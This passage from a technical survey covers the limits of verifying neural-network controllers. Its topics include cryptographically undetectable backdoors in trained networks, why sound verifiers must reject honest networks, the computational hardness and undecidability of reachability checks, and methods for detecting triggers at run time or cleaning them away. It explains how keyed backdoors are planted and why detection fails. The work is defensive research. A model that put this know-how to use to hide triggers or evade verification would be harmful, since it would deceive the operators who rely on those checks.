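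## How far cryptography and computing cost limit such proofs

An operator can bound the harm a compliant controller can do without analysing its network, but most ways of ruling out a backdoor require a verifier to examine the network. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, which limits what any verifier can achieve. Some questions about networks also take too long to answer, and no general method can answer others.

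### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays a company to train a classifier. A dishonest company can replace the agreed training method with a modified one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the answer they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish classifiers trained by the modified method from those trained by the agreed one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

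Under their most general theorem, which covers clients who can only query the classifier, such a backdoor exists for every training method if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. Even a client who reads the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, though the client may notice that the network has an odd extra part.

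Suppose that the original network satisfies some property everywhere and the backdoored network violates it. Any counterexample is then an input on which the two networks disagree. Because no efficient algorithm can find such an input, no efficient verifier can produce a counterexample. A sound verifier also cannot prove the property, because it is false for the backdoored network. The verifier will probably return "unknown" or run until the operator stops it.

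A stronger theorem covers clients who study the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. For two kinds of these networks, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. The proof for one kind depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard, as does much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The proof for the other depends on there being no efficient way to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

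Using the key also requires only a small change to the input. With d inputs, the size of the change is about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number, while the changes that fool an ordinary classifier by accident are typically about √d. For 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.25, these sizes are 10 and 100.

In the stronger theorem, the dishonest supplier follows the training method exactly, uses the right data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If suppliers had to prove cryptographically that they followed the buyer's training instructions, the proof would therefore have to cover the random numbers too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply these numbers, that the supplier could prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case one honest server would be enough.

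Retraining the delivered network may not remove a backdoor. The same paper proves that every network has an equivalent of similar size, with one more layer, that further training by the standard method does not change. An operator who tried to retrain such a network would at least notice that its weights stayed the same.

Other researchers have tried to extend these results to networks used in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that backdoors in larger image classifiers are undetectable when the backdoored network is compared with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, criticise that comparison, and only conjecture that their own backdoor in modern image networks is undetectable.

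### Backdoors that no test can find

A test with unlimited computing power could in principle find all the backdoors described so far. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove a result that holds against those tests too. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer turns n inputs into a smaller number m of values, using random weights that training never changes.
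- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

For these networks, the probability that a test gives a particular verdict differs by at most about √(m/n) between honest and backdoored networks, apart from a logarithmic factor. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.01, so no test can do much better than guessing. The bound can't be made much smaller, because adding up the squares of the first layer's weights gives a test with an advantage of about √(m/n).

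The guarantee is weak for smaller networks. The paper demonstrates its backdoor on a network with 784 inputs and m = 256, for which √(m/n) is 0.57. It leaves the exact value for particular network sizes to future work.

Their backdoor does something different from those in earlier sections. It makes two distant inputs produce almost the same output. With the key, the attacker can find such a partner for every input. Without it, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair whose outputs are anywhere near as close, assuming again that lattice problems are hard. In small trials on a single layer with 100 inputs, the attacker's pairs gave outputs about 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The best pairs that three search methods found without the key were between 0.03 and 0.13 apart. (These backdoors were stronger than the theorem allows for, so its guarantee of undetectability does not cover them.)

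For a controller, this would be a failure to react. Suppose a network reads thousands of temperatures in a furnace and an attacker can shift them in the pattern the key describes. The network would send nearly the same command as before, even if the new temperatures required a different one. But the theorem guarantees only that each input has a partner, and the two may well require the same command. For example, if every pixel of a camera image changes by one shade of grey, the correct command usually stays the same.

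A complete controller would rarely meet the three conditions. The later layers must preserve differences, so they cannot reduce the number of values, and the network has at least m outputs. A controller that sends a single command would therefore need m = 1, and would base every command on one random mixture of its inputs. The theorem better fits a controller in which one network condenses a camera image into a list of features and a second network uses them to choose the command. Two images with nearly the same features would then usually lead to nearly the same command.

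### Why a sound verifier would reject honest networks too

These theorems restrict every verifier, including those that nobody has invented yet. Suppose that a verifier never accepts a backdoored network, and let p be the probability that it accepts an honest one. The verifier is itself a test for telling the two apart:

1. It accepts a backdoored network with probability 0.
2. It accepts an honest network with probability p.
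3. No test's chance of accepting may differ by more than e between the two, so p ≤ e.

If e is 0.01, the verifier rejects at least 99% of honest networks. If it accepted 90% of them, it would also have to accept at least 89% of the backdoored ones. This argument applies only to efficient verifiers under the efficient-test theorems, but to all verifiers under the theorem of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa.

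The verifier may be correct when it rejects an honest network. Honest networks in the class that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa study contain the same kind of pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody knows where they are. A counting argument shows why such pairs are hard to avoid. A network that turns 100 bits into ten numbers has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, possible inputs. Dividing the range of each number into 1,000 equal intervals gives only 10³⁰ combinations of intervals. At least two inputs must therefore agree on all ten numbers to within a thousandth of each number's range, however the network was trained.

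An honest supplier and a dishonest one could deliver identical files, even though the dishonest one has kept a key. Any property of the network is then true of both files or of neither, so no specification can express the condition that nobody knows a trigger. Such a key can also have a legitimate use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that a company could use one to prove that it had trained a particular network.

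The specification therefore has to forbid the weakness itself, regardless of who knows about it, and the designer has to train networks that lack it. Forbidding all pairs of distant inputs with similar outputs would be far too strict for a controller, since a car may correctly brake equally hard in thousands of different situations. The harmful pairs are those in which one input requires a different command. A safety envelope already excludes the most dangerous of these. For example, the furnace controller violates the envelope if temperatures change and it keeps giving a command that is no longer permitted.

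The efficient-test theorems also leave open the possibility that the honest network has no weakness but no efficient verifier can confirm this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a perfect training method whose classifiers are never fooled by small changes to the input. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest company can produce classifiers that can be fooled on every input and that no efficient test can distinguish from the perfect ones. An efficient verifier that certified the perfect classifiers would be such a test, so it cannot exist.

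After further training, the car-following network of Teuber and colleagues passed a sound check except at very small distances. If a training method regularly produces networks that pass such a check, the check can detect a backdoor that violates the checked property in networks trained that way. The theorems therefore rule out verification only for some kinds of network and some kinds of weakness, which is a reason to choose a different kind of network.

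### Controllers with few inputs

Many controllers read far fewer numbers than an image classifier does. The cruise-control network has five inputs. An operator could divide the range of each input into 100 intervals, which splits the input space into 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, small cells. If a verifier checks every cell, it will find any trigger.

The table shows how quickly this becomes impractical. The times assume a computer that checks a million cells per second. The last column gives the length of the longest key the inputs could carry if each had only 100 possible values.

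| Inputs | Cells | Time | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds | 13 bits |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours | 33 bits |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 317 years | 53 bits |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years | 80 bits |
| 128 | 10²⁵⁶ | – | 850 bits |

The quadrotor in the 2026 tool comparison has a state of twelve numbers, while each network in the FAA's runway report takes 128 pixels as input. Splitting each pixel's range into just two intervals would divide the input space into about 3 × 10³⁸ cells.

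A verifier does not always need so many cells, because it can start with large ones and split them only where necessary. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 cells for the quadrotor, but these covered only a small part of the state space. A network with a carefully hidden trigger might require many more splits.

A cryptographic backdoor needs a large input, just as a cipher needs a long key, because otherwise someone could try every possibility. Modern ciphers use keys of at least 128 bits. If a controller has five inputs with 100 possible values each, an operator can try every combination in a few hours. However, computers usually store measurements with far more than two digits, and five double-precision numbers take up 320 bits. Having few inputs is therefore not enough, and the designer should also round the measurements, as in Bak and Tran's proof for aircraft, so that the operator can try every possible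 input.

### The cost of an exact answer

Without rounding, finding an exact answer can require a lot of computation even for a simple network. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove that deciding whether some permitted input produces a forbidden output, the basic question a verifier has to answer, is NP-complete. Their proof repairs flaws in an earlier one. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but an efficient method that always found one, or established that none existed, would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. The problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

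The difficulty comes from the neurons. The most common kind, called a ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If each neuron's on or off state were fixed, the verifier would only have to solve a set of linear inequalities, which is quick. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Most of these combinations never occur if the network has few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the number that can occur as at most about

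n^(h·d),

where d is the number of inputs, h the number of hidden layers and n the number of neurons in each. With one hidden layer of 300 neurons, this is about 2 × 10¹² for five inputs and 5 × 10²⁹ for twelve. With two such layers and five inputs, it is about 6 × 10²⁴.

A verifier can go through the combinations one by one. Froese and colleagues prove that no method that works for every network can be essentially faster, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. They also prove that even a network with a single input can be hard to verify if it has enough layers, because its output can then change direction a huge number of times. An operator who wants a verifiable controller therefore has reason to prefer a shallow network with few inputs. Calculating a network's smallest Lipschitz bound exactly is hard in the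 same way, even for the simple convex networks analysed in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026).

All these results concern the worst case, and real controllers, such as the cruise-control network, are often much easier to verify. But a malicious supplier may deliberately choose a network that is hard to verify. This cannot deceive an operator who rejects any network when the result is "unknown", but under that rule honest suppliers must also deliver networks that the tools can handle.

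### Questions with no general algorithm

The questions so far concern a single command. Questions about the closed loop can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case, however long it runs. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a loop with a ReLU controller can ever reach an unsafe state. The result holds even when the plant is trivial and the network has a fixed number of layers and only three inputs and outputs.

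A loop in which a network controls a plant can act as a computer. The network performs one instruction at each step, and the plant's state serves as the memory. Whether the loop ever reaches a particular state then depends on whether a program ever stops, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. The problem remains even when the network has few inputs, because a single number can hold an unlimited amount of memory if it can be arbitrarily large or have arbitrarily many digits.

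Stability can also be undecidable. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) describes an earlier proof of this for plants with three state variables whose law of motion is continuous and piecewise linear. It also reports a result by Korda for linear plants controlled by ReLU networks. The paper's own theorem concerns model predictive control, the method used by many of the reference controllers that engineers train networks to copy. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves undecidability for a class of plants that evolve in continuous time.

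*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that safety is undecidable in general for nonlinear plants, even within a fixed time horizon and whatever the controller. This is why reachability tools compute an enclosure of the reachable set rather than computing it exactly.

Engineers can still prove that a particular loop is safe by finding an invariant set or a Lyapunov function, and VerSAILLE has produced proofs of safety over unlimited time for real networks. Undecidability means that no search can find a proof for every safe loop and also expose every unsafe one. Real controllers store numbers with limited precision. If the plant model is rounded in the same way, the loop has finitely many states and its safety is decidable, though there may be far too many states to check.

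### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An operator who cannot find a trigger in advance might still notice it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game for functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is, and picks an original function from a given class.
2. Chance selects the trigger from these inputs.
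3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but it may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on as many random inputs as necessary. If the defender has unlimited computing power, its success depends on the class's VC dimension, V, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, suppose the class consists of alarms that each sound above some chosen temperature. At any single temperature, one such alarm sounds and another does not. But an alarm that sounds at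 the lower of two temperatures must also sound at the higher one, so V is 1. More flexible classes have a larger V.

According to the theorem, the defender's best chance of winning is either one half or 1 minus an amount proportional to V·ε, whichever is greater. The defender uses the function's other answers to predict its answer on the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. A reliable prediction needs many more than V examples, but a sample as large as 1/ε will probably include an input whose answer the backdoor altered. The defence therefore works only if V is much smaller than 1/ε.

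For example, if V = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender could use 30,000 examples. The prediction would then be wrong at most about 3% of the time, and the sample would have about a 3% chance of including an altered input. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote reduces the error, and the best achievable error is on the order of 0.1%.

Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, they also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all networks. Decision trees, which reach an answer by asking simple questions about the input, are much easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, the defence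 takes no longer than using the tree once.

No published work appears to have applied this theory to a controller. The theorem covers only functions that give yes-or-no answers, but the paper suggests a version for functions that output numbers. In that version, the backdoor may change the output only slightly on average but must change it by at least 1 on the trigger. This idea applies easily to the valve. If its commands elsewhere follow −0.5x, a command of −9.5 at x = 5 differs by 7 from the expected −2.5.

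The assumption that the trigger is random is a bigger obstacle. Without it, the defender cannot succeed in general, because an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make the original and backdoored functions look alike. But someone who wants to damage a plant will normally choose the trigger, as the shop robot's attacker did.

A controller also makes many decisions. If the defence wrongly raised an alarm on 0.1% of inputs, a car that reads its inputs ten times a second would have about 36 false alarms an hour. The car needs a command each time, and *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) observes that a system for autonomous driving cannot just refuse to answer. The operator would need a trusted controller to take over, and would have to prove that switching to it often was safe.

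### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. It builds on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, so that totals wrap around like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, one chooses a random number u, uses the program to calculate x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the results. Each attempt uses the program three times, so its chance of failing is at most about 45%. The majority answer over many attempts, each with a new u, is almost certainly correct.

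The same trick works on a valve controller if the correct command is known to be proportional to the distance x. Suppose a backdoor makes the controller send −1.9x instead of −0.5x whenever x is between 4 and 5. To find the command for x = 5, the operator repeatedly splits 5 into two random positive parts, such as 2 and 3, and adds the controller's commands for them: −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. In 40% of the splits, one part falls between 4 and 5 and the sum is wrong. The other 60% all give −2.5, so the median over many splits is correct. The operator doesn't need to know where the backdoor is. If the trigger is a water temperature of 60 degrees, the operator has to split the temperature as well, such as into 20 and 40, because otherwise every query would contain the trigger.

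The methods in the paper are more elaborate, since each query has to resemble an ordinary input, on which the network is usually right. They cover three classes of correct answers:

- For yes-or-no functions dominated by a few simple patterns, they produce an entire clean model. These functions include those that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees.
- For outputs that are nearly a linear function of the inputs, they produce a clean answer for one input at a time.
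- For outputs that are nearly a polynomial function of the inputs, they also clean one answer at a time.

The cleaned answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor. This guarantee depends on an assumption about the correct answers but not on how the network works inside, so it applies even to undetectable backdoors. It also holds when the attacker chooses the input, which is a more suitable assumption for a controller than a random trigger.

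A simpler method adds random noise to the input several times and averages the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this neutralises a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the size of the noise can use a larger change. The shop robot's trigger covers a 20-centimetre square, so averaging over positions within 5 centimetres does not weaken it near the centre of the square. Averaging over a metre would weaken the trigger, but it would also make the position that the robot needs for docking less precise.

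No one appears to have applied the methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues to a controller either. If the right command is known to be nearly linear, the network is easy to clean but also largely unnecessary, because an operator with some trustworthy examples could fit a linear controller directly. Networks are most useful where the right command changes in more complicated ways, such as when a car switches from cruising to emergency braking, and the guarantees do not cover those cases. The cleaning procedure also replaces the network's commands with random combinations of them, so a safety proof for the network alone would no longer apply, and the operator would have to verify the network and the procedure together.
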